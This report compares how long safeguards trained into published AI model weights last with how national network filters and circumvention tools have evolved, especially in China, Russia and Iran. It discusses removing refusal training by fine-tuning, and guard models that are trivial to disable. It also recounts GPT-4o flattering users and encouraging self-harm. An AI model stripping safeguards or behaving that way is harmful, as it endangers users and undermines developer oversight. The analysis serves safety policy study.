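# Lessons from network filtering circumvention for the durability of weight-level AI controls

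## What is being compared, and what does durable mean?

A safeguard on an AI model is a measure meant to keep it from causing harm, such as a refusal to help make a weapon. Developers can train a safeguard into the model. Whoever runs the model can also put safeguards around it, by screening what users type and what the model returns, or by closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Which kind lasts longer matters most when a developer publishes the model, because other people can then run and alter it on their own machines.

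Powerful published models are recent, and so is the evidence on how well their safeguards survive. Internet filtering has a much longer record. Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* that researchers were already writing about national internet censorship in the mid-1990s. The people who run filters and those who evade them have had decades of practice since.

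### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A large language model takes in text and produces text based on its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as parameters for the strength of connection between the nodes of a neural network. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers in response to examples. The first and most expensive stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text and gives the model most of its knowledge. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but the product is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it.

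A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes that file for anyone to download, run and change. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. This is less than "open source" implies, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves. Developers of closed models also offer different levels of access. Some let customers use a model only through an app, some accept requests from the customer's own software, and some let customers adjust the model through the company's interface without handing over the file.

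That adjustment is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own drafting, or a hospital on medical notes. *Refusal training* uses the same method. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until it turns such requests down. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, pointed out in a 2025 report on safeguards that this training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities. The knowledge that the model refuses to share is still in its weights, and further fine-tuning can bring it out. Any change to a model's weights or internal activity counts as *tampering*, whether or not the person making it wants to weaken a safeguard.

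A *weight-level control* is a limit that training builds into a model's weights. Examples include refusal training and pretraining data filtering, in which the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from the initial training data so that the model learns less about it. A *deployment-layer control* is a limit enforced by whoever runs the model, such as an input filter, monitoring or an account ban. The Frontier Model Forum groups methods in much the same way, separating those that limit what a model knows or shape how it responds from those that detect misuse or restrict access.

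### Where a control can sit

A *network filter* inspects traffic between the user and the internet and blocks some of it. A typical web filter checks the address a browser requests against a list, then allows or blocks the request. An internet provider or employer usually owns the equipment, but someone else may set the policy, as when a government orders providers to block a site. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016), an Internet Architecture Board document, explains that this approach is appealing because the operator needs no cooperation from the user or the website.

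The lack of cooperation is also the filter's weakness, because users can turn to a *circumvention tool*. This is software or a service that gets people past a network filter, such as a proxy or a virtual private network (VPN). If the traffic is encrypted, the operator can see little more than addresses, packet sizes and timing, and may not even know that people are still reaching a blocked service at its new address. The operator therefore sees only some of the filter's failures, but it has almost complete power to change the filter because it keeps control of the equipment. It has to use that power repeatedly, since Barnes and colleagues report that a list drawn up once is unlikely to have lasting effect. Blocked services move, so somebody has to keep adding and deleting entries.

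A *device-side filter* is blocking software on the user's own computer. A parent, an employer or a government may have chosen it, but the user has the machine. In principle, filtering works better here than in the network, because software at the end of a connection can see the whole exchange, including what encryption hides from equipment in between, and can adapt as soon as new blocking data arrive. Barnes and colleagues recommend filtering at the endpoint wherever possible, provided the user cooperates. An unwilling user "can disable the blocking" or switch to a different device. A controller that relies on the software for reports then loses both the block and the reports, and its updates go to a program that no longer runs.

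When a company keeps a model's weights and offers the model over the internet, every request passes through the company's machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a host can do: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew its April update to GPT-4o and restored an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A host can miss misuse that looks like ordinary use, but it can examine the requests it receives and act on what it finds.

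All of this depends on the company keeping sole possession of the weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights would carry much the same risks as published ones, though they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

**In the weights.** While a company hosts a closed model, it can retrain and replace the model, so it can revise a weight-level control just as it can the rest of the service. Once a developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has a copy of the control it designed, and the developer cannot revise those copies. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the GPT-4o reversal with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. Developers also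 generally cannot observe what people do with their copies. They may find an altered version that someone has posted publicly, but they cannot trace one that is kept private.

The developer can publish a safer version, and a hosting site can take the old one down. Bengio and colleagues think a takedown is a significant barrier to casual misusers. But it doesn't remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere, and nobody has to install the safer version.

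A weight-level control in a published model resembles a device-side filter in that both sit on equipment belonging to the person they are meant to restrain. But blocking software is a separate program that can be switched off, whereas a trained-in refusal is spread through the same weights that make the model useful, so removing it takes some work on those weights. Blocking software can also download a new blocklist overnight, while a downloaded copy of the weights changes only if its holder changes it.

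### Filters that ship with the weights

Developers sometimes publish a filter together with a model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) gives Llama Guard and WildGuard as examples. Both are themselves models, which classify a user's request or the main model's answer as harmful or harmless. Because these guards are published with the main model and have weights of their own, they could easily be mistaken for weight-level controls.

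These guards are still deployment-layer controls. The main model can produce its answer without a guard, and the person running the model decides whether to use one. Leaving the guard out requires no fine-tuning or other change to the main model's weights. Casper and colleagues call these tools "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still credits them with some value against accidental harm and unsophisticated misusers, and as ready-made parts for companies building products. If a bank runs an open-weight model for its customers with a guard in front, the guard is a real control on the customers, because the bank operates it and they cannot bypass it, but it is not a control on the bank's own engineers.

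### Four measures of durability

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the weights, or if doing so is significantly harder than before. They compare this with the rating of household safes. A TL-15 safe should withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Because the rating specifies the attacker, tools and time, a buyer can judge whether the protection is enough.

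The safe rating corresponds to *first-break cost*, the money, time and skill the first person needs to defeat a control. This is nearly all that matters for safes, because opening one doesn't open any others. It may be only a small part of what matters for software, because someone who strips a safeguard out of a model can post the altered weights, and the next person only has to download them. *Follow-on cost* is what each later person needs once someone else has defeated the control. It may be close to nothing, as with the altered weights, or recur, as with a monthly VPN subscription.

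*Repair* means that the controller restores a control after someone has defeated it. Repair may be impossible, slow, or possible only with consequences the controller will not accept. A network operator that cannot tell forbidden encrypted traffic from permitted encrypted traffic could block all of it, but that would also block banking and online shopping. Wendzel and colleagues list such overblocking among the ongoing burdens of censorship, along with equipment, staff and lost reputation.

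The fourth measure is the share of intended targets, the people the controller set out to stop, who get past the control. It is the hardest measure to observe and the easiest to confuse with something else. A filter's leak rate, for example, counts traffic, not people. Batke and Edelson (2025), in *The Locknet*, cite findings that 3 to 25 percent of sensitive traffic gets through China's national filter with no effort at evasion, but this does not show how many people deliberately get round it. The share also depends on *friction*, the small demands on money, time or effort that put people off without making access impossible, and it can change over time. Barnes and colleagues quote a study of the blocking of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, which found no lasting net effect on the number of people downloading from illegal sources. According to that study, the wider literature shows that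 the effects of legal action against file sharing often fade after about six months, so surveys taken in the first and eighth months of the same block could lead to opposite conclusions.

The measure that should count most depends on the harm. Qi and colleagues distinguish an average-case problem, in which an ordinary user might weaken a safeguard by accident, from a worst-case one, in which the developer wants to stop every adversary. A control that halves the number of people who get through is useful against spam. But when one success could kill thousands, the share of people the control stops matters less than whether the few who would try to break it have the resources to succeed.

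The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* combines several of these quantities in one argument for a hosted model. Testers first estimate how much effort a malicious user needs to evade the safeguards. That estimate then goes into a model of how much the effort deters real misuse. After release, the developer monitors for new evasion methods and improves the safeguards in time if the risk rises too high. This last step requires that the developer can still fix the safeguards after release, so the argument does not fully apply to a model with open weights.

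### Two invented controls

Suppose a million people want something that a controller wants to keep from them. Defeating Control A costs $1 million once and nothing afterwards, and the controller cannot repair it. Getting past Control B costs each user $3 a month, and the controller repairs it within weeks. Suppose also that all million people would use a free way through but only 100,000 would pay $3 a month, and that repairs to Control B shut the paying users out one week in every four.

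| Measure | Control A | Control B | More durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-break cost | $1,000,000 | $3 | A |
| Follow-on cost | $0 | $3 a month for each user | B |
| Repair | None | Within weeks | B |
| Share who get past | 0% before the break, 100% after | 10% while the way through is open, 7.5% on average | B |

Control A is more than 300,000 times as strong as Control B by first-break cost. Once someone has broken Control A, Control B is stronger by the other measures, and also by total spending. Breaking Control A costs $1 million once, or $1 each for a million people. Control B's users would together pay $2.7 million every year, even if they paid nothing for the weeks when they were shut out. At $3 a month without interruptions, about 28,000 users would be enough to spend $1 million in a year.

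The result assumes that somebody has $1 million, wants to spend it on breaking Control A, and is willing to share the method. If the only person who pays keeps the method private, Control A still works against everyone else, and if nobody pays, it never fails. Control B lets an average of 75,000 people through at any moment, which would be respectable for a ban on a video site but terrible for a ban on weapons instructions.

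Published weights are like Control A, because copies are free and repair is impossible. The first break may cost far less than $1 million. Casper and colleagues expect that even tamper-resistant training, which aims to keep a safeguard working after someone modifies the weights, will at best make harmful fine-tuning onerous.

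## How have state network filters and circumvention tools changed each other?

China has run a national network filter, often called the Great Firewall, for more than twenty years. Its operators publish little about how it works, so most of what outsiders know comes from researchers who sent test traffic through it and from developers of circumvention tools who noticed when they lost their users in China.

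### Addresses, domain names and keywords

The oldest kind of filter blocks traffic to a list of IP addresses. Wendzel and colleagues point out that this can also block innocent websites, because several sites may share one address. Before loading a page, a browser looks up the address for the site's domain name, and a filter can return a false one. A keyword filter scans the traffic and breaks the connection when it finds a forbidden word.

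Batke and Edelson report in *Evading the Locknet* that Chinese-language sites run from abroad coped with the first two methods by often changing their addresses and domain names. Each change worked until somebody updated the list. The keyword filter examined packets, the small pieces into which computers divide traffic, one at a time, so it missed a word split across two of them. By 2007 it was reassembling the packets, according to earlier measurements cited by Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues in *SoK*, a survey of how governments block circumvention tools.

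Encryption was a much more lasting answer to keyword filtering because it hides the words. The operators of China's filters waited years before adding equipment to deal with encrypted web traffic. Batke and Edelson argue in *The Future of the Locknet* that the operators weighed cost against fear and acted only once encryption had become common enough to worry them.

### Tor's public list

Tor is a free network of servers run by volunteers, called relays, that pass along encrypted traffic so that nobody can easily connect users with the sites they visit. It began operating in 2003. Its designers built it to provide anonymity, and people in China found that it also got them past the country's filter. In 2008 the filter's operators blocked Tor's website, so Tor's supporters put up copies of the site and sent out the software by email.

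Tor's relays were easy to block because its software finds them through a public list. In late 2009 the filter's operators downloaded the list and blocked the addresses on it. Tor had gone six years without such a block only because nobody had tried one.

Tor's developers had expected the move and, two years earlier, had prepared "bridges", relays that appear on no public list. A user could get a few bridge addresses at a time from a web page or by email. The filter's operators collected addresses the same way, from the web page in 2009 and from the email service in 2010. Bridges that people shared privately kept working until 2011.

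China was still blocking nearly all of Tor's public relays in February 2012. For *How China Is Blocking Tor*, Winter and Lindskog (2012) tried to connect to all 2,819 of them from a rented machine in China, and only 47 answered. Three days later, they tried those 47 again and reached one.

### Probing suspected proxies

On October 4, 2011, a user told Tor's developers that private bridges were failing within minutes of their first use in China. Nobody had published the bridges' addresses, so a public list could not explain the failures.

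The filter had started working in two stages. First it looked for connections that set up encryption in the unusual way Tor did. Then a machine under the operators' control contacted the suspected server and posed as a Tor user. If the server replied as a Tor relay would, the filter blocked it. The first stage takes few resources but makes mistakes. Because the second stage corrects them, the operators can act on a weak suspicion without cutting off many ordinary servers.

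A bridge owner could not have recognized all the probes from a list of known addresses. Winter and Lindskog attracted 3,295 probes over 17 days to see where they came from. About half came from a single address, but nearly all the others came from addresses that appeared only once. In *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers*, Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues (2015) later found probes in the logs of one of their own servers going back to January 2013, averaging dozens a day.

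Tor's developers then added another layer of encryption to hide the telltale features of its traffic. They introduced the first version in 2012, and probes were looking for it by January 2013 and for its successor by July. The next generation of disguises targeted the second stage, the probing itself. A server would act as a proxy only for someone who proved knowledge of a secret, which users received separately, so a prober who knew only the address could not confirm that it was a proxy.

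This protected the servers from probing but not from simpler methods. Batke and Edelson write that by 2016 the filter's operators were downloading each new release of Tor's software and blocking the proxy addresses in it before anyone in China could use them. Tschantz and colleagues see a general pattern here. Real censors mostly attacked the steps in which users find a server and connect to it, while academic researchers had put most of their effort into disguising the traffic that follows.

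Tools were also blocked sooner when they became popular. VPN Gate, a network of volunteers' VPN servers, launched in March 2013 and soon had more than 5,000 users in China. The filter blocked its website and central server database three days after the launch, and the filter's operators were soon copying the database more than once a day to keep their blocklist current. Later that year Lantern, another free circumvention tool, grew from 200 Chinese users to 10,000 in two weeks. The filter blocked it shortly afterwards, and only a few users could still connect.

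### Domain fronting and the companies in between

For a few years in the 2010s, some tools used a technique called domain fronting to avoid having to hide their servers. They sent traffic through servers that China did not want to block. An encrypted web connection names a destination in two places, once outside the encryption, where a filter can read it, and once inside. With domain fronting, the outside named an unblocked service at a large cloud company such as Amazon or Google, and the inside named the banned one. The company's servers decrypted the message and passed it on. To stop this, the filter would have had to block the cloud company and everyone who relied on it.

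China's operators knew about domain fronting. Ensafi and colleagues recorded probes that tested whether a server could front for one of Google's cloud services. But Google and Amazon ended the technique themselves in 2018 by reconfiguring their systems. Batke and Edelson report that some observers attribute the decision to pressure from Russia. The messaging apps Signal and Telegram had both used domain fronting, and neither could repair it because the servers belonged to someone else. Attempts to revive it have not restored it to its former scale.

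App stores gave governments another way to act through companies. China forbids companies to offer unapproved VPNs in the mainland versions of their app stores, and Apple complies. Apple doesn't let iPhone owners in China install a rival store, so they have no way to get these VPNs, even though their phones could run them. This works without the filter having to recognize any traffic. CNews' *Приложение «Телега», позволявшее официально обходить блокировку Telegram, закрывается* (2026) describes a similar case in Russia, where Telega, an app that gave people access to Telegram despite a block, announced that it would close on July 1, 2026, after its removal from Apple's App Store.

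Censors can hurt a circumvention group by driving up its hosting bill, even when the hosting company is willing to serve anyone. In 2015 Chinese censors flooded GreatFire, a group that provides circumvention tools, with junk traffic. Its hosting company was charging it $30,000 a day for the traffic, which was a bigger problem than the downtime.

### Telegram and collateral damage

Collateral damage is the harm that overblocking does to other services. Russia's first attempt to block Telegram is a well-known example. Roskomnadzor, the country's internet regulator, ordered the block in April 2018. Telegram moved to IP addresses at Amazon and Google, and Roskomnadzor blocked millions of those companies' addresses in response. Many unrelated websites and apps stopped working, while most Russians who used Telegram could still reach it. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020.

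The regulator had difficulty blocking Telegram because it shared addresses with thousands of harmless services. Tschantz and colleagues argue that the more damaging overblocking is, the more forbidden traffic a censor will let through. A government could stop all circumvention by switching off the internet, as Egypt and Libya did in 2011 and Syria did in 2012. Those shutdowns lasted days or weeks because governments value a working internet more than an end to circumvention.

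Circumvention developers therefore try to make their traffic hard to separate from something valuable. Tschantz and colleagues cite a survey of 1,175 Chinese internet users, which concluded that developers should judge a tool above all by the collateral damage that blocking it would cause. The end of domain fronting is a strong argument against relying on collateral damage alone, because the company that supplies the cover can withdraw it.

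The Russian authorities responded to the events of 2018 with a "sovereign internet" law, which took effect in November 2019 and required every telecommunications operator to install state filtering equipment. According to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), this let Roskomnadzor filter traffic at its own discretion.

### Fully encrypted traffic

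Meanwhile, many people in China had turned to Shadowsocks, a proxy tool that encrypts every byte it sends. Ordinary encrypted web traffic begins with a readable exchange in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt the rest. Fully encrypted traffic, like that of Shadowsocks, has no such exchange and looks random throughout. The tool's designers hoped this would leave filters nothing to recognize.

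China's operators began using the two-stage method against Shadowsocks in May 2019. *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks* (Alice, Bob and colleagues, 2020) describes a sharp rise in blocking in September 2019. Developers then changed the tools so that probing no longer exposed them, and the improved versions worked in China for about 14 months from September 2020.

On November 6, 2021, users reported that their proxy servers had stopped responding. China's filter had begun blocking fully encrypted connections in real time, without needing to probe the servers first. Wu, Sippe and colleagues worked out roughly how by sending test data into and out of China, and reported the results in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023). The filter exempted connections that resembled familiar kinds of traffic and blocked some of the rest, without trying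 to identify proxies directly. A connection could therefore be blocked because it had no recognizable features.

This method is crude and also blocks ordinary traffic. The researchers tested the rules they had inferred on 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado Boulder, without blocking anything, and found that the rules would have stopped about 0.6 percent of them. Because proxies are rare, even that rate could block more ordinary connections than proxy connections. If one connection in every 1,000 goes to a proxy, then out of a million connections the filter would catch at most 1,000 proxy connections and break about 6,000 ordinary ones.

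The operators limited the damage by applying the rules only to certain data centers, where people often rent proxy servers, and by blocking only 26.3 percent of the connections there that matched the rules. A proxy user who made ten connections still had only about a 5 percent chance of avoiding a block, and each block kept that user from reaching the server for three minutes.

The fix came from outside China. Wu and colleagues publicly reported the new blocking ten days after it began and gave developers a first fix on January 13, 2022. By the next day, about ten weeks after the blocking began, three developers had added the fix to their software. Its inventors called it a stopgap that a censor could defeat fairly easily, but it was still working in February 2023, more than a year later. They suggest that censors also have limited resources.

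The operators themselves ended this form of blocking four weeks later. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, a later talk with the same title as the paper, Wu dates the end to March 15, 2023, and shows that blocking of another family of tools, which imitate ordinary encrypted web traffic, had begun in October 2022. Several blocking waves in Wu's timeline fall close to Communist Party meetings and anniversaries. Tighter filtering around sensitive dates is plausible, and researchers have also seen it in Iran, but China has so many such dates that a few matches are weak evidence that any single wave was timed to one.

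### Lantern's decline

Lantern was among the tools whose developers received the fix. At the beginning of 2023, it served more than 4 million users a month in China. Batke and Edelson report that it had fewer than half a million by the beginning of 2025. The block on fully encrypted traffic ended early in that period, so it can hardly explain the decline.

Batke and Edelson link the fall to China's wider campaign against circumvention tools, which has hit free ones especially hard. A free service has to find money for new servers each time the filter blocks the old ones. It also has to be easy for users to find, which makes it easy for the filter's operators to find too. One developer told researchers that a service becomes a target for blocking once it is widely known. Much of the demand has moved to small paid services that spread by word of mouth. These can also fail, but each failure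 affects far fewer people than a block on Lantern does.

### Russia and Iran in 2026

The equipment that Russia installed after 2019 has largely blocked Telegram, which Roskomnadzor failed to do in 2018. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute, reports that Telegram's availability to Russians without a VPN fell to 5 percent in the first ten days of April 2026. Telegram still had more than 94 million users in Russia in the first quarter, so the contest has largely moved to VPNs. Since December 2025 the filters have also been able to detect VLESS, which bne IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services* calls one of the last relatively stable ways to disguise VPN traffic.

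Filtering still causes collateral damage. On April 3, 2026, customers of Russia's largest banks could not pay, transfer money or withdraw cash. The central bank's fast payment system also failed, according to Stezhensky's *Payments fail, cash dries up as outage cripples Russia’s biggest banks*. Bloomberg's *Russia's VPN Crackdown Caused Bank Outage, Telegram Founder Says* (2026) links the outage to overloaded filtering equipment. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, blamed the attempt to block VPNs, though he had an obvious interest in doing so.

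Ten VPN services reported tighter blocking within a week after Russia's parliamentary elections in September, according to Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026). In November the blocking became much faster. Antipov (2026), in *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов. Администраторы VPN рассказали, как ускорились блокировки*, summarizes an analysis of 1.3 million messages that people who run VPN servers exchanged over 15 months. One of them lost 19 IP addresses in one minute on November 5. Another's first server lasted more than a year, the second and third about 40 days each, and the latest four days. By mid-November, some reported that new addresses on two Moscow-based networks failed within one or two minutes.

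These complaints come from one professional community and aren't backed by independent network measurements, so they can't show how much of the country was affected. They also don't explain the speed. Russia finished a 2.27 billion ruble machine-learning filter at about the same time, but Antipov notes that nobody has direct evidence of a link. Separate tests in late November found broken connections to foreign servers on part of one mobile network. Some of the servers belonged to Akamai, which delivers content for Apple and Microsoft.

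Russia is also following China in pressuring companies. Since the summer of 2026 it has barred Russian hosting companies from serving VPNs that bypass its blocks. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* describes a proposal from October to route all foreign traffic through the state's filters and cap each person's use of it. Most VPN servers are abroad, so a cap would limit VPNs without anyone having to detect them. It would also affect people who don't use a VPN, since a Russian web page may load fonts or videos from another country. The ministry had not decided on a final version by the end of October.

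A government that repeatedly fails to recognize circumvention traffic may restrict all traffic it has not approved, as Iran did in 2013. Iran's filters began to identify Tor by one detail of its encryption in January 2011 and by another in September. Tor's developers changed each detail in the same month. Before the presidential election of June 2013, Iran switched to allowing only a short list of approved kinds of traffic to run normally. In tests at the time, encrypted file transfers slowed to about 15 percent of their usual speed, and traffic disguised as random data almost stopped after a minute. Disguising traffic as random data does not help against this kind of filter because the traffic still matches nothing on the approved list.

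That policy also slowed much legitimate traffic, and Iran has not kept circumvention tools out permanently. One provider that Iran had blocked completely adopted a version of the 2022 fix and by February 2023 was serving 850,000 Iranians a day. Telegraf.news' *Дуров объявил о начале «цифрового сопротивления» в мессенджере Telegram* reports that Durov was still citing Iran as a warning to Russia in April 2026, saying that the Iranian ban on Telegram had driven people to VPNs en masse. Iran is still the model of a national network that can run without the wider internet, though, and bne IntelliNews describes the Kremlin as moving toward a similar system. In some parts of Russia, mobile users can already load only approved sites.

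### What made repair possible

A state can restore its filter after a circumvention tool defeats it because the state still controls the network equipment. Batke and Edelson attribute much of China's success to this physical access. The Chinese state directly or indirectly controls the equipment that carries traffic inside the country, and it has kept fairly small the number of connections to the outside world, where a new rule applies to everyone at once.

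A new circumvention tool has to send its data past the filter, so the filter's operators can collect samples of that traffic, test a rule for recognizing it and see what else the rule would block. They can also choose when to start blocking. When a method appeared for encrypting the name of the website a person visits, China blocked all traffic that used it while few people depended on it and the collateral damage was still low. Tool developers can release updates too, but first they have to work out what has changed in a filter they can't inspect.

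A state that can update its filter quickly still needs a way to distinguish its target from other traffic. In 2018, Roskomnadzor could add addresses to its blocklist as fast as it liked, but the addresses did not distinguish Telegram from services hosted alongside it, so each update disrupted other services. Its later equipment could inspect traffic as well as addresses.

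## Why do most people behind a network filter not get past it?

Most people in China never install a circumvention tool, even one that works. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) reported that only around 3 to 5 percent of urban residents in surveys said they used a VPN. Twitter use provides a rough check, because the Chinese filter blocked the site on the mainland but not in Hong Kong. The mainland had around 100 times as many people online, but about the same number of users regularly posted from each place.

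### Censorship as a tax

Roberts compares this kind of censorship to a tax. The Great Firewall makes information harder to get, because a person has to find a VPN, install it and often pay for it. People who badly want something on the other side go to that trouble. Others settle for a Chinese website or app that does much the same job. Batke and Edelson quote a user who set up a family chat on Signal but could not get their parents to switch, because everything else in the parents' lives happened on WeChat. The user's mother disapproved of censorship but had no motivation to get round it.

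Roberts distinguishes this friction from fear and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment, which falls mainly on journalists, activists and others with a large audience. Flooding means burying unwelcome news under other material. Roberts and two colleagues estimated that Chinese government workers write about 448 million distracting social media posts a year.

Even slight friction can have a measurable effect. *Censored* (Roberts, 2018) reports that moderators on Chinese social media delete posts more slowly at weekends, when fewer of them are at work. People also discuss sensitive events for longer when the events fall on a weekend than when they fall on a weekday.

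The book also argues that a leaky filter suits the government better than a perfect one would. To frighten people, a government has to tell them what it forbids, which can make them curious or angry. In one experiment, people who saw a simulated block page while trying to read an article became more likely to keep seeking information about the topic and less likely to support internet regulation. Friction is harder to notice, because a page that fails to load may look like a bad connection. Friction also separates the minority who get past the filter, who tend to be younger, richer and better educated, from the public they would need to reach to have much political influence.

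A 2015 survey of urban residents in China supports much of this. *Censored* reports that 60 percent of respondents had ever used the internet, and that 52 percent of those users knew that the Great Firewall existed and that there were ways round it. Five percent of all respondents had ever got past it. Out of every 100 urban residents, 40 had never been online, 29 had been online but did not know about the filter and the ways round it, 26 knew but had never got past it, and 5 had got past it. Most of the people who stayed behind the filter had not considered whether getting past it was worth the trouble, because they did not know that they could.

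Those who did know but did not get past the filter mostly told the survey that they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much bother. Very few mentioned fear, though people who are afraid of their government may not admit it to a stranger. Fear also varies from place to place. The description of filtering as a tax fits poorly for Uyghurs in northwest China, where Batke and Edelson note that merely having a circumvention app on a phone can be grounds for detention.

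### How many people get past the filter?

The Chinese government publishes no figures on how many people have circumvention tools, and outside estimates differ by a factor of ten. Batke and Edelson cite estimates from 2015 and 2018 that about 30 percent of China's internet users had such tools, and a 2022 estimate closer to 3 percent. They warn that these estimates often come from small samples or online surveys, or from firms and researchers who don't explain their methods.

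The 30 percent figure for 2015 is hard to reconcile with the urban survey of the same year. If 5 percent of all urban residents had ever got past the filter, then only about 8 percent of those who had ever been online had done so. An online poll that attracts keen internet users could easily produce a figure several times as high.

The measured rate of circumvention depends heavily on who is surveyed. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) surveyed undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015. At one of the country's top universities, 22 percent already used a circumvention tool, compared with 3.4 percent at the other, which ranked slightly lower.

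All the estimates put most internet users behind the filter, and even the highest estimate of circumvention leaves 70 percent of them there. The estimates are too weak to show a trend, though taken at face value they mean that nine out of ten users gave up circumvention between 2018 and 2022. Batke and Edelson think that a crackdown on VPNs, which began in 2017, probably explains much of the apparent fall, and that Chinese substitutes for foreign apps also reduced demand. Both explanations are plausible, but so is a change in counting method.

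### Giving the way out away

To test whether friction alone keeps people behind the filter, Chen and Yang gave students a free 18-month subscription to one of the best circumvention tools in China, which normally cost $25 a month. The tool took less than a minute to set up and then ran automatically on phones and computers. The researchers tracked the students throughout the 18 months.

The researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news. For two months they sent these students newsletters about blocked news sites. For the next two months the students could take quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Some students without the free tool received the same newsletters and quizzes, so that the researchers could test whether encouragement alone had an effect.

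| Group | Students | Free tool | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Control with encouragement | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access | 313 | Yes | No |
| Access with encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |
| Existing users of other tools | 331 | No | No |

Accounts of the experiment give different sizes because they use numbers from different stages of the paper. Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views* gives 1,800 students, while *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, from SCCEI, a research center at Stanford, gives roughly 1,400. The first survey was completed by 1,807 students. The researchers set aside the 331 who already used a circumvention tool and randomly assigned the other 1,476 to the four remaining groups. Of those 1,476, 963 students (about two-thirds) received the free tool. The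 last survey was completed by 1,372 students, including some of the existing users.

Only 55 percent of the students who got access without encouragement activated the tool, despite repeated reminders. The researchers also gave away 100 subscriptions to Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86 percent of the winners activated theirs within a week, so the students were not simply ignoring free offers.

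More than a quarter of the access-only students who activated the tool then barely used it. The rest spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of that on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. But fewer than 5 percent of these active users regularly visited foreign news sites. Some may have read political news on social media, where encryption hid the pages from the researchers, but the active users did not use foreign sites more when sensitive news broke.

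The quizzes had a visible effect on reading, but the newsletters did not. Among students who had activated the tool, time on the *New York Times* site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week and stayed up after the payments stopped. Encouragement also raised the share of students who activated the tool by 14 percentage points.

When the free subscriptions ran out, the researchers offered the tool to everyone for $4.50 a month. About 23 percent of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid for it, compared with less than 1 percent of the control group. Counting students who planned to buy another tool, 52 percent of the encouraged group were likely to keep their access.

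Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated the value of foreign news. Fear is a less convincing explanation, because $2.50 would hardly make up for a serious risk of punishment. The students also knew that the tool logged their browsing, yet most of those who used it visited a pornographic site at least once. The researchers also checked whether students hid their opinions in surveys. When asked directly, 68.9 percent said they did not completely trust the central government. The figure was nearly the same, 69.7 percent, with a method that concealed each person's answer.

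The students were unusual in that four-fifths of them attended the top university. Nearly a quarter of them had dropped out of the study by the last survey, although the rate was similar in every group. Still, if demand for blocked news was low among some of the country's most privileged and politically engaged young people, it was probably not much higher in the rest of the population.

The idea of a tax doesn't fully explain the experiment's results. Removing the fee and most of the trouble got many students onto Google and YouTube, but hardly any onto the news sites that the government most wants to keep from them. They first had to learn that those sites were worth visiting, which is hard behind the filter. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang suggests that growing up with a blocked internet may itself have kept demand low.

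Chen and Yang also simulated what would happen if every student got the free tool. The share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a large leak of offshore financial records in 2016, rose by only 3 percentage points. Giving everyone the encouragement as well raised it by another 30 points, to 98 percent. About half of the increase came from students telling their roommates. The Panama Papers were an easy case, since 56 percent of students with neither treatment nor a treated roommate already knew the answer. The simulation also assumes that the government would not react. Still, it suggests that the filter could survive a large supply of free tools more easily than a lasting rise in curiosity.

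### What the paying minority buys

People who do want to get past the filter can now do so for less than the price of the students' discounted subscription. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the paid proxy services that Chinese users call airports, probably after the paper-plane logo of Shadowsocks. Customers typically buy a monthly data allowance, as they would for a mobile phone.

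Between October 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,667 people who regularly get past the filter. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 55 percent said they used airports, while the same share ran their own proxy servers. Those who used only airports paid a median of $2.80 a month, almost exactly the price of getting past the invented Control B.

The 55 percent is a share of people who already circumvent the filter, so it can't be compared with the estimates of 3 or 30 percent. The respondents also had more technical skill and motivation than most circumventors, because the researchers recruited them through X, Telegram and an online forum about censorship, with help from a trusted organization in that community. Habib and colleagues do not expect this to have biased the results toward airports. The sample may even understate the importance of airports, because few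 ordinary users could run a server instead.

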